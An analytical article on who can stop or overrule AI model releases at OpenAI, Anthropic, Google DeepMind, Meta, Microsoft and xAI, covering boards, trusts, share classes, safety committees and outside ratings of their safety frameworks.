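Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the Group's board. If the Foundation's board acts by majority, removing a Group director takes six votes, and at least four must come from other Group directors or the director being removed. Those who voted for removal would be dismissing a colleague they work with regularly, and perhaps admitting that they had missed the same problem.

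OpenAI can answer that the mission-only rule binds these directors on both boards, so they have no conflict when the subject is safety. This is a fair legal point, but in practice the same nine people spend the rest of their time on the Group's growth, where they may legitimately consider profit, and must set those concerns aside when a safety issue comes up. The Group's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide the annual training that the memorandum requires to help directors keep the two roles apart.

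Several directors also have business ties to OpenAI or its market. Not For Private Gain counted six out of ten before Christiano joined. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, while David Vélez and Robin Vince run financial companies that are OpenAI customers. A majority of the Group's directors must be independent, but the Group's board decides who qualifies. Owning a stake in a supplier or buying a lot of ChatGPT subscriptions gives a director another reason to want OpenAI to do well, though it doesn't make them reckless about catastrophe.

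To reduce the overlap, both states required a second Foundation-only director within a year. Christiano's appointment clearly meets Delaware's version. California's version is less clear, because it calls for "at least one *current* NFP director", meaning a director of the nonprofit, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read literally, "current" means in office in October 2025, which would have required an existing director to leave the Group's board. But it could also mean in office at the deadline, and the OpenAI Foundation presented the appointment as building on its commitments to both states.

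### Information and staff

Kolter's lack of a vote on the Group's board matters less than it seems, because his committee can refuse a release even if that board wants it. He needs information from the board's meetings. Under the memorandum, he receives everything the Group's directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information that reaches them. This clause won't help him learn of a problem that managers don't report to the board.

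The committee could learn more with staff of its own. When the restructuring was agreed, Nathan Calvin of the policy nonprofit Encode told O'Brien he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff. Almost a year later, Not For Private Gain, whose report Calvin co-wrote, found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the Group. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group "ensures safety" and described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization".

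The Group must provide the staff and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if they disagree about what that means, the Foundation's board decides. The board could, for example, request ten engineers to check safety tests for the committee, but they would be company employees whose careers depend on the managers whose work they were checking. Independent staff employed by the Foundation would serve the committee better, and the Foundation can presumably afford them, since its stake in the Group is worth well over $100 billion.

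Employees can also take concerns to the committee directly, but only if they feel safe doing so. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote to the committee that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that people working on safety see risks before anyone else does. Their letter gives only one side of a dispute about their dismissal. But a committee with few or no staff depends heavily on people working on safety, so it has good reason to find out whether employees are afraid to speak openly.

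Outside assessors may become another source of information for the committee. In November 2026, OpenAI began admitting four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its models' alignment and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They would be most useful to the committee if they reported to it directly, and not only to the managers whose work they were assessing.

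Christiano, the new committee member, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can currently verify very little about his own committee. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not published the contract behind the committee's approval right, the board resolution that defines its authority, or the agreement on its staff and resources. The Group also owed a public report on its progress towards the mission, due around the end of October, and Not For Private Gain asked the Group to describe in it what the committee had done.

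### Better than which alternative?

Lawyers who doubt the arrangement still think it improved on what OpenAI first proposed. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement, mainly because of the mission-only rule, but maintained that the restructuring went against OpenAI's charitable purpose. The campaign's 2026 report describes the remaining protections as "notably weaker" than those in OpenAI's previous structure. Both judgements can be true because the attorneys general saved much of what the first plan would have discarded but did not restore everything investors had previously accepted.

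Calvin said in 2025 that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could turn out to be "words on paper". The memorandum gives a determined committee a strong legal position, but it does much less to make a committee act if it lacks that determination. This is because it does not require the committee to investigate a model or to explain publicly why it allowed a model's release.

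### The planned share listing

OpenAI filed confidential papers for a stock market listing in June 2026 but said it had not decided when to go ahead, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026). The company's finance chief reportedly told employees in August that it would be public in 2027 or sooner.

There is no sign so far that the plan has changed the Foundation's powers. When Not For Private Gain checked in September, the Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring. A listing would not by itself give new shareholders a vote on directors, because the Group would need the Foundation's approval to create shares with that right. The campaign still wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive.

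The larger risk is that a stock market listing makes the powers harder to use. OpenAI loses money and needs a lot of capital, and halting an important model could push its share price down within hours. The Foundation would lose more than almost anyone, because the same shares pay for its charitable work. The committee's members would know about these losses, even though the mission-only rule forbids them to consider shareholders' losses when they decide on safety.

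A public prospectus could also answer some of the open questions. Investors will want to know who can stop a product they help fund, and on what grounds, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to describe the committee's contract in more detail than it has.

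## The powers of Anthropic's trust, board and founders

A nonprofit appoints all of OpenAI's directors, but at Anthropic the Long-Term Benefit Trust shares that power with the company's seven co-founders. The Trust chooses a majority of the board, and the founders have just over half the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. However, the founders have a say over one of the Trust's four directors, and together with the employees they can apparently overrule the Trust altogether.

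Anthropic went public under these rules. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had closed its public offering of 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each. Investors paid about $93.5 billion and got very little control.

### The Trust before the listing

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who helped design the trust, describes it as a Delaware "purpose trust". Its five voting trustees must pursue a purpose, whereas most trusts hold property for particular people, who can sue trustees that neglect them. The trustees' power comes from Class T stock, which pays them nothing but lets them elect directors.

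The Trust's right to elect directors grew in stages. It began with one seat on a board of five, and was to get a second and then a third as time passed or as Anthropic raised enough money. Anthropic said in 2023 that the Trust would choose a majority of the board within four years. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor who has followed the Trust, interprets that as a promise to reach that point by September 2027.

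Anthropic raised the money much faster than that. By May 2024 it had raised $7 billion in a year, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), an automated check of the company's certificate of incorporation, dates the final stage to November 2024. The wiki's dates are not entirely consistent, so this date is approximate.

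If it is right, the Trust took about 17 months to use its full rights. It appointed Jay Kreps in May 2024 and Reed Hastings in May 2025, but its appointees were not a majority of the board until Vas Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026. Kingston answered "Kinda" to the question of whether the Trust really elects a majority, as promised.

Anthropic therefore met its public deadline more than a year early, but the trustees probably could have appointed a majority of the board much sooner. Until Chris Liddell joined in February 2026, the two Amodeis and an investor outnumbered the directors the Trust had chosen. Good candidates without conflicts of interest are hard to find, which may explain the delay. Still, the Trust's main power went partly unused while Anthropic's models became far more capable.

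The rules also changed, which matters more than the delay. The 2023 design let the Trust fill three of five board seats by itself, a majority. It now fills three of seven by itself. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* reports that the Trust also nominates a fourth director, but that nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. Shareholders elect the remaining three. On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic wrote that the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of directors, but the Trust needs the committee's consent to appoint or remove the fourth director in that majority.

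### Five classes of shares

Anthropic's share structure combines two older devices and gives them to different holders. Meta gives its founder special shares that outvote everyone else's, while the New York Times Company lets one class of shares, mostly held by a family trust, elect most of its directors. Lichtenberg (2026) makes both comparisons in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

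| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | General matters and the three shareholder-elected directors; one vote per share | No end date |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unrelated buyer |
| T | The Trust (one share) | The directors who make up the board's majority, with the exception for the fourth | No fixed date, though Anthropic has planned for its disappearance |
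| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | The same matters as Class A, with 50.1 per cent of all votes | After most of the founders have left |
| E | Employees other than the founders | "Certain limited matters" | When Class F ends |

Only Classes A and N give their holders a share of the company's value. The other three exist purely for voting.

The Class F share always carries 50.1 per cent of the vote, however many new shares Anthropic issues. Each founder who remains a member of Founder LLC has one vote on how to cast the share's votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority decides, so four of the seven founders can direct more than half of Anthropic's votes. Dario and Daniela Amodei need two of the other five to agree with them. Dario Amodei therefore has less power over Anthropic than Mark Zuckerberg has over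 Meta, because Zuckerberg controls Meta's vote personally.

Dario Amodei also votes shares belonging to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). But these are ordinary Class A shares, and they matter little compared with the founders' joint 50.1 per cent.

Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that an employee's voting power depends almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. Pledging a large part of one's wealth is much more common among effective altruists than in the rest of the technology industry, so employees with ties to the AI safety community probably hold a disproportionate share of Class E votes. The community has no right to elect anyone at an AI company, but these votes may be the closest it has to one.

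Anthropic expects to outlast its founders and has planned for that. Once Class F ends, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). A hostile buyer would then have to wait for several annual elections to replace the whole board. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run the company at that stage, but thinks this will happen well after Anthropic expects AI to transform the world. If he is right, the decisions the Trust was created to influence will already have been made by the time it is strongest.

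### Who can replace the chief executive

The board hires and dismisses Anthropic's chief executive. The trustees have no direct power to do so, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Suppose they learn that Dario Amodei has hidden an alarming test result from the board, and they want him gone:

1. They ask the four directors they chose to dismiss him. Four votes out of seven are enough, even if everyone else on the board objects.
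2. If one of the three directors whom the Trust elects by itself refuses, the trustees can replace that director and ask for another vote.
3. If the fourth director refuses, the trustees need the nominating committee's consent to replace her. If the committee says no, Amodei survives by four votes to three.

Amodei might have to abstain from a vote on his own job, but the motion would still fail in a three-to-three tie. The outcome depends on the director whom the Trust and the founders must agree on.

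The founders can't dismiss Amodei by themselves either. Their votes decide who fills the three shareholder seats, one short of a board majority. Four founders could refuse to re-elect him as a director, but he would remain chief executive until the board removed him.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control board nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. The Standard attributes Anthropic's exemption to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating committee. So the Trust's power qualifies the company for an exemption that helps a founder limit the Trust's choice of directors. Despite the exemption, the audit and compensation committees consist entirely of independent directors, according to Financial Express.

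During OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. Time reports that he told them it could not. His answer is more believable because the trustees, who have no stake in the company, are too far removed from the chief executive to dismiss him over a weekend. That distance is a weakness for anyone who wants the trustees to act in an emergency. Israel's answer was also too strong, because four directors who agree can still dismiss the chief executive, as four did at OpenAI.

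### Who can block a release

On the day of the listing, Stokel-Walker asked who at Anthropic gets to say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the mission. Anthropic's executives have the first chance to reject a new model. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the tests and safeguards it wants for more capable models, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer carries it out. Jared Kaplan took over this job from Sam McCandlish when Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. Under that version, Kaplan and the chief executive decided whether a model needed stronger safeguards and settled any questions about its release.

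Kaplan understands the technical evidence far better than most directors could. But he and McCandlish are co-founders with votes in Founder LLC, and Kaplan's shares were worth about $20 billion at the offering price. He is part of the management whose decisions an overseer would want to check. The 2024 policy gave the board the final say on changes to the policy and required it to consult the Trust, but not to get the Trust's permission.

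The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members were Narasimhan and Liddell when Anthropic published its prospectus in October. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when a model has passed the company's own tests. The Standard's account of Anthropic's committee mentions no such power. If the committee has to go through the full board, its two members need two more votes to stop a release.

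The full board can order managers to hold a model back, and the four directors whom the Trust chose could do this without the founders' agreement. Anthropic's directors must balance the mission against profit, whereas OpenAI's must consider only the mission on safety and security matters. An Anthropic director who thinks a model is slightly too dangerous may therefore lawfully weigh the lost revenue. Directors who choose caution are also legally protected if their decision is informed and they have no personal conflict, according to CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026). Anthropic warned investors that its board might not resolve conflicts between the mission and profit in their favour.

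The trustees can object to a model's release but cannot forbid it. The 2023 certificate entitled them to advance notice of certain key board actions that could materially affect the company's business or organisation. A board decision to launch an important model might qualify, but a launch that managers approved themselves would not, so the trustees would need some other arrangement to be sure of hearing about it.

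Notice is useful only if the trustees have time to respond. If they heard on Monday about a launch planned for Friday and thought the tests for biological weapons were too weak, they could call the directors and the chief executive and argue for a delay, which might well work. If it didn't, they could replace three directors by Friday, provided they had three qualified people ready, but they could still lose the vote by four to three.

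Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, similarly told the Associated Press that the Trust cannot determine everyday decisions, and that trustees who disagree with the directors "may not be able to remove a majority". The trustees must therefore rely mostly on persuasion to influence a particular release, though they have more influence over releases in general because they choose most of the people who can stop one.

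### Who can end or overrule the Trust

The best-known criticism of the Trust is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 essay from the website AI Lab Watch. It pointed out that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. If a few large investors had enough votes to abolish the Trust, trustees who opposed them would risk losing their powers. The trustees would know this, so investors might get their way without calling a vote. The essay concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

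The Trust's designers had already explained why an override existed. In 2023, Anthropic called it a "failsafe" for an experimental structure and said that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power. The lawyers writing for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance defended it as a protection for stockholders against the trustees' actions. This argument is reasonable, because the trustees choose their own successors and somebody has to be able to correct them if they go badly wrong. But the essay's main complaint was that outsiders could not tell how easy the override was to use, and the designers' explanation did not resolve that.

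Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, made a related criticism shortly before the listing. Fortune (2026) describes a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure is better than OpenAI's but does not remove the tension between mission and investors. Anthropic, like OpenAI, puts a mission-driven body in control of a public benefit corporation. However, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate that body, a power OpenAI's investors lack.

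Two accounts of the vote needed to do this have circulated. In the older one, the threshold is 85 per cent of voting power. According to Longterm Wiki, this figure comes from the certificate of incorporation in force before the listing and replaced an earlier threshold of 75 per cent. The certificate also allowed a second route, which required 75 per cent of the founders' voting common stock and apparently votes from other holders. The seven founders own almost equal amounts, so six of them would have had to agree.

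Mowshowitz, whose account is newer, concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. The prospectus's cover does not state the required majority. It does show that Anthropic planned to issue the Class F share just before the offering closed and to create Class E when the offering was complete, so the old certificate cannot fully describe how shareholders vote now. His account is therefore the better guide to the listed company. The 85 per cent rule may have survived as a second way to overrule the Trust, but the cover does not confirm this.

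The founders' 50.1 per cent would make a large difference under any rule that counted all votes together:

| Share of all votes needed | Could the Class F share do it alone? | Support it would need from all other votes | Could everyone else do it without Class F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Yes | None | No |
| 75 per cent | No | About 50 per cent | No |
| 85 per cent | No | About 70 per cent | No |

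Under the 85 per cent rule, the founders would start with 50.1 per cent of the votes and need another 34.9 points, which is about 70 per cent of the remaining votes. They also have about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some options and shares they have not yet received. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that reporters expected, those shares might supply five of the missing points. But many small investors never vote. If a fifth of the remaining 49.9 per cent went unused, the founders would need about 87 per cent of the rest. An 85 per cent rule would therefore protect the Trust well against everyone, including the founders.

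Outside investors could also no longer abolish the Trust without the founders, because they would have only 49.9 per cent of the vote even if they all voted together. This assumes that the founders' special share counts in a vote on the Trust, which seems likely given Mowshowitz's reading. Fried was right that a group of shareholders could end the Trust, but the listing seems to have moved that power from investors to the founders and staff. Amazon and Google, the investors a sceptic in 2024 had most reason to fear, mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no ordinary vote. Rijo also reports that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent.

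The prospectus confirms the essay's more basic point that the Trust is not permanent. The Standard reports that Anthropic planned for the possibility that the Class T share will cease to exist, in order to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even then, directors would have to follow the provisions on the company's public purpose.

For the AI safety community, an override by founders and employees may be no worse than an independent Trust. Several founders worked on AI safety long before Anthropic existed, and the employees with the most Class E votes may well care about it too. Mowshowitz, by contrast, sees the Trust as a body for good governance rather than AI safety. If future trustees appointed directors who wanted to drop Anthropic's safeguards, the founders and staff could override the trustees.

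The override is more worrying when the founders want to release a model and the trustees want to wait. The trustees are the only people in the structure with no money at stake, while the people who could remove their power own shares that might lose value in a long delay. At OpenAI in 2023, employees got their chief executive back by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees might be able to force a similar reversal through a vote, which would leave the company intact.

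The need for employees' votes could still restrain the founders. Many of those employees train and test the models, so they would know whether the trustees' concerns had merit. They would also have to vote against the body Anthropic created to protect its mission, a mission that some of them presumably joined the company to serve. The strength of this protection depends on the size of the majority required among employees, which is the most useful figure still missing.

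### What outside investors can do

The listing made it easier for outsiders to take the directors to court. Shareholders who own 2 per cent of a public benefit corporation's stock, or $2 million worth of it, can sue its directors for neglecting its public purpose. Two per cent of a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $30 billion, but $2 million buys about 24,100 shares at the offering price. A safety group with one wealthy donor could now afford to bring a case, and several smaller shareholders could combine their holdings to reach the threshold.

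Winning would be much harder, because directors who made an informed decision and had no personal conflict have strong protection, and Delaware's courts have decided very few cases about public benefit corporations. CNA reports that a Delaware judge decided in 2026 that such corporations need not get the highest reasonable price when they are for sale. Anthropic's directors could therefore put its mission first and reject a higher offer from a buyer they considered reckless.

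Some investors have influence that does not depend on votes. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so holding back a profitable model might cost Anthropic well more than the lost sales. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and Anthropic must pay for much of that whether it uses it or not. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to survive a delay of a few months but not necessarily one of several years. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) already expects the company to ask shareholders for patience as it burns through billions of dollars.

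Gadinis thinks public reporting could influence Anthropic as much as its unusual structure does, because a listed company has to answer questions from many people and wants investors to trust it. Investors and safety researchers will mostly ask different questions, but both have good reason to ask how many employee votes it takes to overrule the Trust.

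## Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, and outside ratings of company governance

Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have no equivalent of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation. Their safety staff advise managers, who answer to an ordinary corporate board. At all of these companies except Microsoft, founders have enough votes to choose that board. People who fear a catastrophe can influence decisions only by persuading someone senior each time. The founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, foresaw this problem and spent years trying to avoid it.

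### DeepMind's attempts at independence

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman asked for an ethics board when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. They also wanted to keep their technology out of military uses such as autonomous weapons, according to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, an essay on LessWrong.

Outside oversight soon caused trouble for DeepMind. *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, which discusses a book about the company, says Hassabis hoped to manage the danger of AI by gathering the best developers in one team, much like the Manhattan Project. Elon Musk and Reid Hoffman heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX. Both then backed OpenAI, which angered Hassabis. People who understand a laboratory's plans well enough to judge them may also be able to compete with it.

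The founders also asked Google for a new legal structure. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the founders had considered a form used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

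In 2019, Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it less than two weeks later, after employees objected to some of its members.

Google's military work later tested the concessions DeepMind's founders had won in 2014. After staff revolted over a defence contract, Google publicly pledged in 2018 not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge in February 2025. Nolan (2026) reports in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Google agreed in April 2026 to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to reconsider. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, spent months arguing against the deal internally and resigned in June.

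Many people who worry about frontier risk have no objection to defence contracts, so the dispute is weak evidence of how Google would treat a model that might escape control. It does show that a founder's condition of sale gives limited protection when no outside body can enforce it. Google kept to a policy against weapons for years, then dropped it when its managers changed their minds.

In August 2026, Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind. Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of the laboratory and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it, leads Gemini's development and reports to Pichai. Hassabis said he wanted time to focus on the big picture and help influence what was coming. An Alphabet spokesperson told Reuters that he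 would study the effects of artificial general intelligence on society and have few direct reports.

Google DeepMind is a division of Google, so its chair does not have the power over the division's head that a company's chair has over its chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. Google disputed that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. Even if Google is right, Hassabis no longer has the authority to delay models and instead advises on them.

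### Who reviews safety at Google

Google has several internal safety bodies. The oldest is the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews DeepMind's research, projects and partnerships against Google's AI principles. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names the council's chairs as Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice-president for responsibility.

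Legg leads a separate AGI Safety Council, which, according to Google DeepMind (2025), analyses the risks of artificial general intelligence and recommends safety measures. Legg has feared AI for longer than almost anyone else in the industry, so the safety community's concerns are represented at a senior level, but the council's power to make recommendations is much weaker than a veto.

Another body, the Launch Review forum, approves model releases. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) also describes an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and Alphabet directors, which gives some members of the parent company's board a regular reason to discuss advanced AI. All of these councils are part of the company whose decisions they review.

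Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out how the laboratory should handle a dangerous capability. Staff identify the risk, estimate its size without safeguards, add safeguards, and estimate the remaining risk. Someone must then decide whether to accept that risk. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, before a general release, staff must write a safety case, an evidence-based argument that they have reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, and an "appropriate corporate governance body" must approve it.

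The phrase leaves Google free to choose the body. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the version published in April 2026, calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and says the framework still depends on internal judgement with little external accountability. If Legg's council thought a safety case too weak and the approving body disagreed, Legg could appeal to Kavukcuoglu, Pichai and perhaps Alphabet's directors, but he could not hold the model back himself.

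Alphabet's directors depend in turn on Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, whose shares together carried a little over half of Alphabet's votes in 2025. Page's views are rather different from Legg's. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* recounts that Musk objected strongly to Page's opinion that worrying about AI replacing humanity was "speciesist".

In August 2026, Google decided to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from DeepMind to its global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. Some members feared losing access to Gemini's developers and asked to join research teams that were staying in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its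 responsibility teams closer together would make them better able to inform safety.

Moving testers away from the people whose work they test can make them more independent. But global affairs is an odd place for them, because it manages Google's relations with governments, and a bad test result might make that harder. The testers also need to know what the developers are building. If they learn about a new capability late, the approving body will judge a safety case based on incomplete tests.

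### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

A founder who owns a small part of a company can control it if his shares carry extra votes. If he owns 13 per cent of the shares, and each of his carries ten votes while everyone else's carries one, he has 130 votes for every 87 held by the other shareholders, or about 60 per cent of the total. Mark Zuckerberg had roughly this position at Meta in 2025. Musk also controls most of the votes at SpaceX.

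A director of either company who wants to delay a dangerous model can argue, vote against its release or resign. A majority of the board could order the delay and even dismiss the founder as chief executive, but Zuckerberg or Musk could then use his own votes to elect directors who would reinstate him. Sam Altman, by contrast, needed a revolt by OpenAI's staff and investors to get his job back in 2023. Before challenging either founder, most directors would realise that he could replace them.

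Meta has voluntarily given up some control over content moderation. In 2020 it created an Oversight Board, which it funds through a separate trust, and the board's decisions about individual Facebook and Instagram posts bind the company. Meta has not created an equivalent for AI models. Its published framework for frontier AI gives a "leadership team" the choice to approve a model, ask for more tests or require more safeguards.

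Zuckerberg's most senior AI adviser is Alexandr Wang, who runs Meta's superintelligence laboratory. In 2025, Wang co-wrote a paper on the dangers superintelligence poses to national security. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Wang has therefore publicly expressed concern about these dangers, although his job is to make Meta's models more capable.

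Hendrycks became a safety adviser to xAI when Musk launched it in 2023. Few people are more central to the AI safety community, since his organisation published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI that year. But he has no vote at the company, and Musk can ignore his advice.

xAI also started with a legal commitment that it later abandoned. Fan and Nguyen compare it with OpenAI and Anthropic as a start-up that wrote a public purpose into its structure, in this case advancing humanity's collective understanding of the universe. xAI was then a public benefit corporation, but it gave up that status in 2024, well before it became part of SpaceX. Giving it up probably made little practical difference, although it removed one argument that a cautious director could have used.

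### Microsoft and the leading Chinese developers

No shareholder controls Microsoft, so its directors could realistically overrule or replace Satya Nadella, who is both chief executive and chair. The board's environmental, social and public policy committee oversees what Microsoft calls responsible AI, along with subjects such as climate change and human rights. Responsible AI mostly concerns fairness, privacy and reliability rather than catastrophic risks.

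Below the board, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, share the main responsibility. They lead a Responsible AI Council, while an Office of Responsible AI writes the internal rules. Under Microsoft's framework for its most capable models, staff assess dangerous capabilities and recommend how to release each model safely. Although Microsoft's board has more power over its chief executive than Meta's or SpaceX's board has over its own, the framework leaves release decisions to executive officers or their delegates.

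Microsoft and OpenAI also shared a Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve major models before either company used them with the public. In 2024, Microsoft confirmed that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in small tests of its Bing search engine in India before the board had approved it. The tests did no known harm, but the case shows that a review body needs a way to learn when a product team has gone ahead without approval.

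Outsiders know much less about the leading Chinese developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the safety commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul nor published a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Zhipu AI had signed the commitments but not published a framework. These companies may still test for dangerous capabilities, and they answer to regulators who review public chatbots. DeepSeek resembles Meta in that its founder, Liang Wenfeng, controls the company.

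### One concerned founder or a committee

There is a serious argument that a founder with full control could protect the public better than any committee. OpenAI's directors failed to sustain their decision to fire Sam Altman in 2023, partly because of pressure from investors and employees. A founder with most of the votes does not have to fear dismissal, so he could halt a model even if the financial loss would get an ordinary chief executive fired. He could also act on the day he saw the test results, while a committee would have to wait for managers to send it the data.

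The argument depends on the founder acting on his concern even when doing so hurts his business. Musk is the best available test, because he has warned about AI for more than a decade and controls xAI, which builds Grok. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft safety framework set specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber attack. xAI published the final framework the next month without the draft's thresholds.

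xAI also released Grok 4 without a model card, a document that describes a model and the results of its safety tests, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. There may be an innocent explanation for the missing thresholds, since companies revise drafts and xAI may have decided that these were a poor measure of danger. But a committee with the power to object could have demanded that explanation before the release. Musk did not have to give one to anybody.

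Musk's concern may also have been partly distrust of Google, which would give him no reason to slow xAI down. *Book review: The Infinity Machine* describes his early fears of Google's power as strange to read now that he has merged his own AI company into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

Hassabis and Legg have been about as consistent in their concern as any leaders in the industry, but Google could refuse them independence and sign contracts their staff opposed. They may still have made Google more careful, for example by building a large safety research team that it might never have hired without them. Hassabis has also sought oversight from outside the company. *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* describes his proposal to govern frontier laboratories through a standards body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers.

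Two cases are not enough to settle the matter, but Musk's record counts against relying on one person. In Jane Mansbridge's terms, founder control is selection without sanction, so the AI safety community has to hope that the founder and his successor share its priorities. A committee can also choose badly, but its members can correct one another, and somebody can replace them.

A safety committee also needs protection from the founder. Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee at board level. Under that requirement, Musk could still have chosen the committee's members at xAI before the merger and removed any who refused to approve a release. The requirement would help much more if it also had someone other than the founder appoint the members, or at least made them hard to dismiss.

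### How the companies score

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria. They based the criteria on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, so they expected low scores from a young industry. The criteria fall into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The governance part covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, audits, board oversight, the company's attitude to risk, and transparency.

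The table sets the scores of the six companies that matter most here beside the people who choose their boards:

| Company | Who chooses most of the board | Overall score | Governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Trust, with the founders' consent for one seat | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | 33% | 35% |
| Microsoft | Ordinary shareholders | 18% | 25% |
| xAI | Musk, through SpaceX | 16% | 16% |
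| Meta | Zuckerberg | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | Page and Brin, through Alphabet | 20% | 12% |
| Median of all 12 companies | | 18% | 20% |

The two companies with a separate body to protect their mission have the highest governance scores of the six, and the three under founder control have the lowest. Someone who distrusts founder control would predict this, but six companies are too few to establish a cause. Anthropic and OpenAI may have unusual structures and fuller safety documents because people who worried about AI founded them.

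Even the highest-rated companies have large gaps. The median score for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was zero. Anthropic scored 75 per cent because it describes such a role in detail, while Microsoft scored 25 per cent for mentioning a similar one. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

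Several companies measure their risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. If one company releases a model with weaker safeguards, the next can say its own release adds little to the danger. A company that adopted the best practices from across the 12 frameworks would have scored 75 per cent for governance, so most could improve a lot by copying one another.

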